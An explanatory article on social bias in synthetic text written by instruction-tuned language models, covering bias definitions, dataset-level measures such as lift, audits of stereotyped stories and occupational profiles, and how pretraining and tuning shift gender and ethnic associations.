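# Bias and stereotypes in synthetic text from instruction-tuned language models, and the limits of automatic bias detection

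## What is synthetic text, and what counts as bias in it?

Synthetic text is text that a language model writes for use in a dataset. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict which words come next, and it can write essays, exam questions, dialogues or biographies in almost any quantity. Developers use this text to train and test other models. Kapania et al. (2025) list among its uses training sets, benchmarks, test cases, and the scores and labels that human annotators used to supply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the practice grew from a niche technique into a core component of training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) cites Nemotron-CC, a dataset whose makers had a model rephrase two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

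Synthetic text carries the social biases of the model that generated it. A reader can see some of these biases in a single sentence. Others appear only as patterns across thousands of texts, but most automatic filters check one text at a time.

### From seed to trained model

A synthetic dataset usually starts from seeds, the material that the generator (the model that writes the synthetic text) builds on. The well-known Self-Instruct method started with 175 example tasks, which a pretrained model expanded into more than 52,000 instructions, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). Seeds can also be web pages or invented people. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* contains 6 million fictional Americans, and Meyer and Corneil describe in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* how the company uses such personas to seed training data for its Nemotron models.

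To build the FinePhrase dataset, Niklaus and colleagues combined pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with four prompts, which ask for a maths problem with its solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a tutorial. SmolLM2, a model from late 2024 that is small by current standards at 1.7 billion parameters, generated 1.35 billion samples from them, totalling 486 billion tokens. The team released the dataset with the prompts and code. To find out which recipe gave the most useful text, they had trained small models from scratch on mixtures, by default half synthetic text and half ordinary web text.

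Dataset builders normally filter synthetic text before releasing it, but they filter for different things, and a dataset can pass through this filtering without anyone checking it for bias. For the Portuguese dataset in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), three Qwen2.5 models wrote 11.2 million samples, which the developers screened for quality and for overlap with benchmark questions. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a much lighter filter to avoid altering the distribution of the text, removing documents from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that were far too short or far too long. Niklaus and colleagues did not filter for or against any topic.

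### Why generators are instruction-tuned

A base model, which has only been pretrained, just continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning is the further training that makes it follow requests. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for stories about fictional workers. They had to give the base version a first-person description ending in the opening words of a story, but they could simply instruct the tuned versions to write a narrative of at most 300 words.

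Tuning often has several stages. OLMo 3 first trains on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers with one marked as better (direct preference optimisation), and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check, receiving a reward for correct answers.

Dataset builders favour tuned models because much more of their output is usable. For telecommunications troubleshooting questions, *Think Less, Label Better* (2025) reports a yield of 3.4% from the base model Qwen3-14B-Base and 76.9% from the smaller, tuned Qwen3-8B.

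Instruction-tuned models produce less varied text than base models. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) generated data with the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. Across 500 newsgroup messages, with the choice of topic left to the model, the tuned version covered 14 of the 20 possible topics and the base version covered 19. The tuned version's maths problems were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.421, against 0.313 for the base version (identical texts would score 1). When generating texts about people, a model with less varied output may well describe the same kind of person repeatedly.

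### Bias, stereotype and representational harm

A technical report on AI from ISO, the international standards body, defines bias as systematic differences in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) start from that definition in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. For datasets, they use the same report's narrower definition of data bias as properties of the data that, if unaddressed, lead to AI systems that perform better or worse for different groups.

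A stereotype is a generalised belief about the traits or behaviour of a social group. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, follow sociologists in distinguishing it from prejudice, which is a negative feeling towards a group, and from discrimination, which is action that disadvantages one. Stereotypes can sound like compliments. The survey's examples include the beliefs that Asian people are good at maths and that people with disabilities are always inspirational, both of which assign a fixed characteristic to people because of their group.

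Representational harm is the damage text does by spreading demeaning or subordinating attitudes towards a group. It can occur without anyone losing a job or a loan, though it can have practical effects later. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who did not see themselves in a profession were less likely to think the career was open to them.

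Researchers do not use these words consistently. Görge and colleagues write that many studies of language technology never define bias, or define it in ways that conflict with the rest of the field. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that inconsistent definitions obscure the biases in the datasets researchers use to test for fairness.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the text with. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores models against two targets, real-world shares and an even split, and finds that the models match neither. By its figures, women make up 21% of software developers in the United States. A generator that made 21% of its fictional developers women would match the real-world share but fall 29 percentage points short of an even split. *More Women,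 Same Stereotypes* (2025) adds a third comparison, people's ratings of how male or female an occupation seems, and uses it alongside US labour statistics.

Van der Linden and colleagues warn against treating the population figures as the right answer. They argue that labour statistics are a descriptive baseline, and that text which reproduces them faithfully can make existing inequalities look natural. They also note that adding more of an under-represented group does not always help, citing Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. NVIDIA aligned its personas with census and labour data, which makes sense for a dataset meant to mirror the American population. A developer might reasonably want something else for a set of stories about careers written for schoolchildren.

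In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) showed 247 participants in the United Kingdom associations that language models had produced, such as a link between a group and a type of job. Participants rated whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether the pattern is common in the real world, so they could answer yes to both.

### Item-level and dataset-level bias

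Görge and colleagues sort types of data bias by the level at which they can be measured. Item-level bias, which they call instance-level, is visible in a single text, while dataset-level bias shows only in frequencies across many texts. The table gives the main types from their taxonomy, with shortened definitions.

| Level | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Hate speech and toxicity | Language that attacks or threatens a group, or incites hatred of it |
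| Item | Derogatory language | Slurs and insults aimed at a group |
| Item | Exclusionary norms | Writing that treats the dominant group as the normal case |
| Item | Explicit stereotype | A stated belief about a group's traits or behaviour |
| Dataset | Representation bias | Groups do not appear in equal numbers |
| Dataset | Population bias | The data do not match the target population |
| Dataset | Implicit stereotype | A group and a trait go together, though no single sentence states the link |
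| Dataset | Lexical bias | Words on some topic, such as family, cluster around one group |

The disagreement over baselines also applies to this scheme. Representation bias is measured against equal numbers and population bias against the real population, so a dataset can be free of both only if the real population is evenly split.

The levels are also less distinct than a table suggests. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap, and at least one placement looks doubtful. They put erasure, the omission of a group's language and experiences, at the item level. Some texts leave a group out of a story in which it plainly belongs, but more often an omission becomes noticeable only when many texts leave out the same people.

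The two kinds of bias still call for different methods. Le Jeune and colleagues observe that most earlier studies of free-form writing scored outputs one at a time and looked for overtly harmful ones, which recent models rarely produce. Biases that appear only in the distribution of many outputs therefore went largely unstudied.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 short biographies, 4,800 of them about women. The biographies describe 500 nurses, 480 of whom are women. If occupation and gender were unrelated in this dataset, about 240 of the nurses would be women.

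A convenient measure of such an association is its lift: how many times more often a trait appears with a group than in the dataset as a whole. In the notation of Le Jeune and colleagues, for a value *a* of one attribute and a value *b* of another,

Lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*B* = *b* | *A* = *a*) / P(*B* = *b*).

Let *a* be "nurse" and *b* be "woman". Women are 480 of the 500 nurses, a share of 0.96, and 4,800 of the 10,000 people in the dataset, a share of 0.48. The lift is 0.96 / 0.48 = 2.0. Calculating it the other way also gives 2.0, since 10% of the women are nurses, compared with 5% of everyone.

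Yet none of the 480 biographies is objectionable on its own. Each describes a woman who works as a nurse, and an editor who read them one by one would have no reason to remove any of them.

A simple count of men and women would not reveal the problem either, because the skew is in how gender is paired with occupation. Görge and colleagues measure representation bias by adding up the gaps between each group's actual share and an even share, then halving the total. They apply this score to counts of words such as "she" and "father", but it works just as well on biographies. For the full 10,000, the score is (0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.02, very close to perfect balance. For the nurses alone, it is 0.46, and the highest possible value with two groups is 0.5.

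Lift is unreliable when the numbers are small. If the dataset contained only four nurses, all of them women, the lift would be 2.08, but chance alone would produce four women about one time in twenty even if there were no real association. To guard against this, Le Jeune and colleagues keep only associations that are statistically significant and also have a lift of at least 2. The lift cut-off excludes associations with any trait shared by more than half the dataset, because lift can never exceed 1 divided by the trait's overall share. If women had been 52% of the biographies, the lift would be only 1.92 even if every nurse were a woman, and the association would be excluded.

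Lift also compares a dataset only with itself. Nursing is a mostly female occupation, so a dataset that matched the workforce exactly would also show a lift above 1. The lift of 2.0 shows that the association exists, but whether it counts as bias depends on the baseline and on what the text is for.

The invented numbers are plausible. Van der Linden and colleagues prompted four models from 2025 and earlier (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium) to write profiles of people in 41 occupations. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, from which they collected 1,000. The models mostly gave each occupation a single dominant gender.

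### Detectors and their errors

A detector is any automatic procedure that flags text as biased or harmful, whether it uses a word list or another language model. Many detectors give each text a score and flag the texts that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful texts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce either rate, so a developer who lowers it to catch more harmful text generally has to accept more false alarms.

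The stereotype filter of Görge and colleagues has both concerns built into it. A language model first marks every sentence that might contain a stereotype, with a prompt designed for high recall. A further step scores how strongly each marked sentence expresses the stereotype, which weeds out false positives, and the filter removes the sentences that score above a preset threshold. (Models fine-tuned on the team's debiased data did not consistently do better on tests of bias.)

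Calculating recall and the false positive rate requires labeling each text as harmful or harmless by itself. In the nurse example, every text is harmless by itself, so an item-level detector with 100% recall and no false positives would pass all 10,000 biographies, even though 96% of the nurses are women.

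## Which stereotypes appear in text written by language models?

Real language models produce patterns similar to the one in the invented nurse example. When researchers ask a model for thousands of stories or character profiles and count who appears in them, they find that non-binary characters often have creative jobs and that almost every housekeeper is Hispanic.

### Stories with one attribute fixed

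Le Jeune and colleagues published one of the largest of these audits in May 2026. Their dataset, StereoTales, contains about 650,000 stories in ten languages, written by 23 models ranging from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Six of the seven authors work at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing. But the team has released the stories, ratings and code, so others can check the results.

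Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character and one situation, such as a Muslim character fixing a broken computer, and left the rest of the story to the model. The team combined 79 values of 19 attributes, including religion, income and housing, with 36 situations to make 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the prompt components into each language by hand. Each model wrote 36 stories for each attribute value in each of the ten languages, or 360 per value.

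The prompt specified a story of about 200 words that reveals many details of the character's background, and it listed examples such as ethnicity, education and immigration status. These stories are easy to analyse, but they contain more demographic detail than most fiction. The results therefore describe which details a model supplies when the prompt requires them.

Three small models then read each story and recorded the main character's attributes. The team took the majority answer and entered "unknown" when the three disagreed or the story gave no clear evidence. In a check of 30 English and French stories, the recorded values matched the authors' reading 86.5% of the time and contradicted it 4.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models recorded "unknown" where a human reader could infer an answer.

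### From counts to associations

The team built a table of counts for each model and each pair of attributes. The table for religion and occupation shows how many of the model's Jewish characters work in finance, how many of its Hindu characters work on farms, and so on. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a table at least that uneven if the two attributes were unrelated.

A very weak relationship can still be statistically significant, so the team also set a minimum strength, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The minimum was 0.3/√*d*, where *d* is one less than the number of values in whichever attribute has fewer. Religion has six values in this scheme, so the minimum for religion and occupation is 0.3/√5, or about 0.13.

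Within each table that passed, the team tested every pair of values for over-representation and kept the significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. About one in twenty tests on unrelated attributes would come out significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the team corrected for the thousands of tests at both stages.

The lift was the same in both directions in the nurse example, but it can differ in StereoTales because each direction comes from a different set of stories. When the prompt specified that a character was Jewish, nine of the 23 models passed the cut-off for placing the character in business, finance or law. Twelve models passed it for making characters Jewish when the prompt specified an occupation in those fields.

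Lift cannot rise very high for common traits, so the cut-off hides some gender stereotypes. Only three models passed the cut-off for putting women in administrative and support jobs. But when the team dropped the cut-off for a separate comparison of languages, those jobs were linked to women in all ten.

### The associations that models share

The procedure produced 1,580 distinct associations. About eight of the UK participants rated each one on whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype, and the team called an association harmful if its median rating was at least 4 on a five-point scale. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each model also produced roughly 200 benign ones.

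The table lists some of the harmful associations. Each arrow points from the attribute in the prompt to the one the model added, and the last column gives the raters' majority view on whether the pattern is common in real life.

| Association | Models (of 23) | Common in reality? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary → arts and creative industries | 23 | Yes |
| Low income → basic education | 23 | Yes |
| Unemployed → homeless | 15 | Yes |
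| Christian → basic education | 12 | Yes |
| Business, finance or law → Jewish | 12 | No |
| Jewish → business, finance or law | 9 | No |
| Low income → immigrant | 6 | Yes |
| Agricultural work → illiterate | 5 | Yes |
| Woman → administrative and support jobs | 3 | Yes |

The division between harmful and benign associations is imprecise. Participants saw only the pairings, not the stories, and the median of eight opinions could easily have been different. They rated a link between poor health and disability as harmful, but a link between being a child and being homeless as harmless. The difference between a model with 30 harmful associations and one with 35 probably means little.

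A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models (a fifth, according to an appendix to the paper), even though the models come from ten companies in the United States, Europe and China. This much overlap would be surprising if each company had introduced its own biases by accident. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that shared training data and similar tuning methods are the cause.

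Larger models did no better, with a median of 34 harmful associations for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Models that rank higher on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, tended to produce slightly more (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). Google's and Alibaba's models mostly had higher counts than those of OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, but the audit included too few models per company to test the difference.

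### Near-perfect scores on BBQ

Some of the same models score almost perfectly on standard bias tests. BBQ, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions. A typical question is which of two people, perhaps an old man and a young one, struggles with technology. If the accompanying text gives no evidence either way, the correct answer is that there is not enough information. Le Jeune and colleagues cite a score of 99.7% from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. In the story audit, however, the same model made characters in finance disproportionately Jewish and gave Christian characters little education.

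These results are compatible because the two tasks require different abilities. A BBQ question presents the stereotype and includes a safe answer option, so a model can score well by learning to recognize such questions and decline to guess.

A request for a story has no such option. The character needs a job, and almost any job is acceptable. As with the nurses, the bias lies in making the same choice too often, and the model writes each story without seeing the others. To avoid the bias, it would have to vary its choices almost at random across thousands of separate requests, which multiple-choice tests don't measure.

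The models could recognise these stereotypes, since their ratings of the associations' harmfulness broadly agreed with those of the human participants.

### Different languages, different stereotypes

About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages that the authors associate with developing countries. A minority of harmful associations appeared in all ten languages, including links between poverty and disability and between conservatism and retirement.

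Stories in French, Italian and Dutch had similar sets of harmful associations, although Dutch is not closely related to the other two languages. The overlap between Spanish and Portuguese was weaker. The paper attributes these groupings to culture, and the characters' origins fit that explanation. Among characters whose origin was given, 84% of those in the Hindi stories came from South Asia, and 80% of those in the Portuguese stories came from Latin America.

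The figure of one half may be an overestimate because there are only 36 stories per attribute value in each language. With samples this small, a weak association can reach significance in one language and narrowly miss it in another, so it looks specific to one language when it is not. Dropping the lift cut-off removed one source of distortion, since a group that is common in one language's stories cannot reach a high lift there, but it did not solve the problem of small samples.

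Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether models write more harmful associations about a group when prompted in the language of a country or region where that group is a minority, using a list of groups fixed in advance. As predicted, English prompts produced more harmful associations about Latin Americans than prompts in other languages did, and Dutch prompts produced more about people from the Middle East. But only seven of the 26 comparisons with enough data were significant in the predicted direction, while four were significant in the opposite direction and 15 were inconclusive. The test therefore gives only partial support to the plausible idea that models adopt local prejudices.

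Three of the four reversals concerned Christians, who had more harmful associations in languages where they are the majority than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The models appear to have linked the word "Christian" to a stereotype about poor immigrants that has little to do with religion. In the English stories, 78% of Christian characters had low incomes, 46% came from Latin America and nearly half were immigrants. Any audit that counts pairs of attributes can mislabel a stereotype in this way.

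### Asking for stories without stereotypes

Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether an extra sentence in the prompt would reduce stereotypes, using 3,555 prompts and all 23 models. One version of the prompt had no fairness instruction, another asked for a story with a focus on fairness and objectivity, and the third told the model not to propagate or rely on stereotypes.

Asking for fairness made no measurable difference. With the neutral prompt, the team found 393 associations that appeared in at least two models, compared with 379 for the fairness prompt. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the number to 327, a statistically significant drop.

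The evidence is weaker for harmful associations. Their number fell from 94 to 81 with the ban, but after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, this drop could be due to chance. The neutral prompt had also produced 64 of those 81. A direct instruction may help a little, but most of the harmful associations remained.

### Who does which job

Le Jeune and colleagues compared each model only with itself. Van der Linden and colleagues compared models with the American workforce, using official labour statistics for 2023, in an audit of occupational profiles that appeared at the FAccT conference in 2026. Their prompt asked for a profile of a person in a given job in the United States, with fields that included gender and ethnicity. They report more than 1.5 million profiles in total, but their counts for each occupation add up to about 1.27 million.

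The team separated two ways in which generated profiles can differ from the workforce. Suppose that women hold 10%, 50% and 90% of the jobs in three occupations. If the generated profiles are 20%, 60% and 100% women, the generator has shifted every occupation by 10 percentage points. If they are 2%, 50% and 98% women, it has exaggerated the existing differences, but the average is still correct, so comparing only averages would miss the exaggeration.

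To measure both, the team fitted a curve (a logistic regression) that predicts a group's share of the generated profiles in an occupation from its real share. The shift is the gap between the curve and the real share at the group's median occupation. The exaggeration is measured by the steepness of the curve. A positive slope figure means that occupations differ more in the profiles than in reality, and a negative one means that they differ less. The table shows the results for the four models combined, with gaps in percentage points.

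| Group | Average gap | Gap at median occupation | Slope relative to reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |
| Women | Slightly positive | −6.1 | +0.17 |

The result for Black workers is the most consistent, as all four models underrepresented them by about 11 points at the median occupation. The negative slope means less exaggeration, but the curve is flat because the models produced hardly any Black workers in most occupations, whatever the real share. The exceptions were a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

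The average for Asian workers is misleading because extreme results in certain jobs push it up. In Mistral-medium's profiles of biologists, for instance, the Asian share was 87 percentage points above the real one. At the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral-medium and DeepSeek V3.1 all produced slightly too few Asian workers, and only Gemini 2.5 produced too many. Hispanic workers were most visibly over-represented among housekeepers, by about 48 percentage points across the models.

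Part of the shortfall in White workers arises because the official statistics can count a worker in more than one group. Someone who is both Hispanic and White counts twice, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their profiles more than one label. This is probably why the four average gaps add up to −11 rather than zero. Double counting could explain roughly a third of the White shortfall, but the rest would still be large.

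In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 came close. The models usually chose the gender that is in the majority in reality, which exaggerated the real imbalance. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation they chose the other gender, and in 20 of those 27 they chose women. Women are 23% of American chefs, yet they were a majority of the chefs that each model produced. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, while the real share is 20%.

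Whether women are over- or under-represented overall, and by how much, depends on the calculation. Combining the models gives the shortfall of 6.1 points in the table, but separate curves for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek show women over-represented by 7 to 11 points at the median occupation. The exaggeration is a more reliable finding because it appears in the combined data and in every model except Gemini, where it is close to zero.

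Models understate some inequalities rather than exaggerating them. In the occupations where van der Linden and colleagues could compare pay, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries.

### Prompts that name no group

Stereotypes also appear when the prompt gives no demographic information. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 only a set of answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire and asked each model to imagine the person who had given them. The 826 sets of answers came from GPT-4o rather than from people, and the researchers repeated the exercise ten times.

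Given the same questionnaire answers, the five models generated characters with very different demographics. All of Llama 3.2-3B's characters were men, while 91% of GPT-3.5's were women. In three of the models, at least 98% of characters were White. None of the characters were Muslim or Jewish, and most were around 30 and lived in large American cities, although the questionnaire does not mention a country.

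The researchers then changed the answers to give every character the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary characters rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly changed in the other three models. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism with being non-binary, and they worry that the models are treating an identity as a disorder. High scores also go with creativity and liberal politics, so the models may instead have been responding to signs of unconventionality. That would still be a stereotype, and would still fill a dataset with non-binary characters who have antisocial personalities.

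An older study, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), used ordinary story prompts about Americans at school, at work or in relationships, without mentioning race, gender or sexual orientation. In late 2023, the researchers collected 500,000 short texts from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, models that are now several generations old. They inferred gender from pronouns and similar words, and estimated race from first names, mainly with Florida voter records.

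Half of the prompts asked for one character, or two on equal terms. The other half put one character in a stronger position, such as a star student who helps a struggling classmate. Making the roles unequal changed who appeared. In the school stories with unequal roles, the star student was named Maria 364 times and John 5,239 times. The struggling student was named Maria 13,580 times and John 3,005 times. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her native language.

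Some of the study's most striking figures need careful interpretation. Shieh and colleagues calculate that Claude 2.0 was about 1,300 times as likely to make a Latino male student the struggling one as the star. A ratio that large arises when almost no Latino male students appear as the star, so a few more would change it drastically. The counts for individual names are more reliable evidence of the same pattern.

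Shieh and colleagues left identity out of their prompts partly because they saw a weakness in earlier studies, including developers' audits of their own models. Those studies mostly used prompts that name a group, such as an unfinished sentence about a Black woman's job. A developer can train a model to respond carefully to such prompts without learning how it responds to a request for a story about two students.

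### How much depends on the prompt

The audits differ on whether models write about too many White people or too few. In the 2023 stories, White characters were over-represented by about 25% to 34% relative to the US census. In the occupational profiles, the share of White workers was far below the real one. Both studies tested GPT-4, possibly in different versions, and found opposite results for it. GPT-4o, given only questionnaire answers, made 99% of its characters White.

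Changes between model versions may explain some of this, but the methods also differ. A prompt with a field for ethnicity makes the model state one, and a company's efforts to increase diversity may work mainly in that case. When a story doesn't state a character's race, researchers have to guess it from a name. Van der Linden and colleagues used only one prompt and acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter the results. A figure such as −31 points therefore describes a model's response to a particular request and should not be used as a general measure of its bias.

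The categories are also coarse. The labour statistics have only two gender categories, so the occupational audit could not include non-binary workers. The StereoTales attributes have no separate value for caste, even though the audit includes Hindi stories. None of its ten languages is from sub-Saharan Africa. The participants who judged harm all lived in the United Kingdom, and 90% of them were White, so they may well have missed stereotypes that a reader in India or Ukraine would recognise immediately.

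Both audits with a population baseline, the occupational profiles and the 2023 stories, used American figures, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would misrepresent nurses in Brazil or engineers in Iran. All four teams also wrote their own prompts, mostly direct requests for a character. Their counts therefore give no direct estimate for a dataset like FinePhrase, whose prompts are for maths problems, tables and tutorials, and where people may appear only in passing.

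## How do a model's biases get into the text it writes?

A model can acquire a bias at any stage of its training, and the prompts and settings used to generate text can then strengthen or weaken it. Much of the evidence about training comes from OLMo, because the Allen Institute publishes the training data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models.

### Pretraining text

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the link between gender and occupation from pretraining text to the trained model. They studied the first OLMo 7B, from 2024, and Dolma, its pretraining dataset of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often male words ("he", "father") and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation.

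Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The gender makeup of the workforce explains part of this pattern, but women's share in the text was generally lower than in American labour statistics. The counts are rough because a sentence about a nurse and her male patient contains words for both genders.

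The researchers then had the base model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the nurse". They kept only the texts that mentioned a single gender and measured how far each occupation was from an even split, on a scale from 0 (even) to 0.5 (one gender only). The average was 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the base model's texts. For construction jobs it rose from 0.37 to 0.43, so women's share fell from about 13% to about 7%. The counting method may explain part of the increase, because discarding texts that mention both genders tends to raise the majority gender's share.

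This comparison shows that the model's biases resemble those of its training text, but the team did not retrain the model on different text to see whether the biases changed. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) reports more direct tests, in which researchers introduced bias in a controlled way. The effect varied with the model's design, and some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew more than others. The period the training text came from also affected the results.

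Developers can search pretraining text for bias before they use it. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from IBM that finds mentions of demographic groups, then classifies how favourably the text portrays them.

Pretraining text is also no longer written only by people. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Alibaba used its instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. A base model may therefore already have some of an earlier tuned model's tendencies.

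### Tuning on instructions and preferences

Thaler and colleagues also tested two tuned versions of OLMo 7B, one with supervised fine-tuning only and the other, called Instruct, with preference tuning as well. The table gives the average distance from an even split for some groups of occupations.

| Occupations | Dolma | Base | Fine-tuned | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
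| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Protective services | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All 220 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The averages for Dolma and Instruct are the same, but relative to an even split, Dolma contains too few women in most occupations, while Instruct produced too many. Tuning raised women's share almost everywhere, but unevenly, and traditionally male jobs remained the most male. Compared with Dolma, women's share in Instruct's texts was 52 percentage points higher in the life and social sciences but only 7 points higher in installation and repair.

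The tuning data offer a partial explanation. In the fine-tuning data, 61% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations were male, closer to an even split than in Dolma. In the preference data, the preferred answers had a smaller gender imbalance (12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%), so training the model towards them may have pushed it towards writing about women. But both sets of answers still leaned male, so the data do not obviously explain why Instruct went past an even split.

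In October 2026, Gadhia and colleagues published a more detailed study of tuning, using the newer OLMo 3. They compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base version and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and the final stage of reinforcement learning. Each version wrote stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. Some prompts stated the worker's gender, while others told the model to fill in missing details, such as name, gender and ethnicity. The four versions wrote 19,200 stories in total, half for each kind of prompt.

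The researchers used another model, Flan-T5-XL, to label which gender the first model had chosen for the characters. They checked it on stories whose prompts stated a gender, where its labels matched the prompt 90.5% of the time and gave the other gender 5.5% of the time.

Every tuned version in the study was more likely than the base version to make the worker a woman. The odds of a woman, meaning the probability of a woman divided by the probability of the alternative, were 2.31 times as high as in the base version after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise women's share of the generated workers in an occupation from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%.

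The evidence is stronger for the overall increase than for an increase at every stage. The 95% confidence intervals for the three tuned versions overlap heavily, from 1.72–3.11 after fine-tuning to 2.14–4.62 after the last stage, so the later stages may have added little. The largest increase, between the base version and the first tuned one, also coincides with a change in the prompt from an unfinished description to a direct instruction. Thaler and colleagues had to change their prompts at the same point, so the wording could explain some of the apparent effect of tuning in both studies.

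A character's gender depended far more on occupation than on the training stage. Compared with an artist, a nurse had 7.4 times the odds of being a woman, an engineer 0.23 times and a carpenter 0.006 times. The odds for nurses were more than a thousand times those for carpenters, whereas all the tuning together roughly tripled the odds. After tuning, the models made women more common than in the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, where characters were still the least likely to be women. A model can thus overrepresent women overall and still reproduce the stereotype about which jobs women do.

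### An unexplained shift

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data. They found 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, or 7.7% more female words. If the model had started out even and copied that ratio, the odds of a woman would have risen by a factor of about 1.08, far less than 2.31. The passages that mention the 15 occupations were mostly about men, which would push the model toward men.

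The audit's total for 2.1 million examples could hide a small group of examples with a large effect, such as short stories whose main characters are mostly women. The audit also did not cover the preference data or the pretraining text. The last training stage is hard to connect with gender because it rewards answers that a program can check.

The base versions of the two OLMo generations also differ. The first OLMo wrote about too few women, while OLMo 3, in a preliminary test, wrote about a higher share of women than the labour statistics show for nearly all of the 84 occupations. The training text may have changed, but the task also changed, and a request to invent a person with a name and a gender may bring out different associations than an unfinished sentence about a typical day at work.

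Both studies count only men and women. Pavasovic, Martin and colleagues (2024), mostly from Meta, criticised the bias tests commonly used on tuned models for the same narrow focus on dominant categories.

### Changes in how the stories describe people

Tuning also changed the stories in which the prompt stated the worker's gender. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied between stories written from the same prompt. In the base version, stories about women varied slightly more than stories about men. After each stage of tuning, stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than in the base version. For women, the increase was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and not statistically significant after the later stages. The tuned versions therefore wrote more uniform stories about women than about men.

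The increase in variety for men is surprising because tuning made Llama-3.1-70B's output less varied in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. The effect of tuning on variety may depend on the model and the task.

Education affected how favourably the stories portrayed people more than gender did. A university education raised the favourability score by about half a standard deviation, compared with a gender difference of 0.20 in the base version. Teachers and professors scored highest, and mechanics lowest. A dataset builder who checked only for gender bias would miss this preference for educated, professional characters.

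### Overt and covert prejudice

Tuning can change how a model describes a group when asked directly while leaving its other associations with the group in place. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, *Nature*, 2024) reports that tuned models described African Americans with positive words such as "passionate" and "intelligent" but still showed prejudice against people based on their dialect. Training on human feedback had reduced the overt stereotypes without affecting the covert ones, which widened the gap between the two. Resnik (2025) discusses these results at length in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*.

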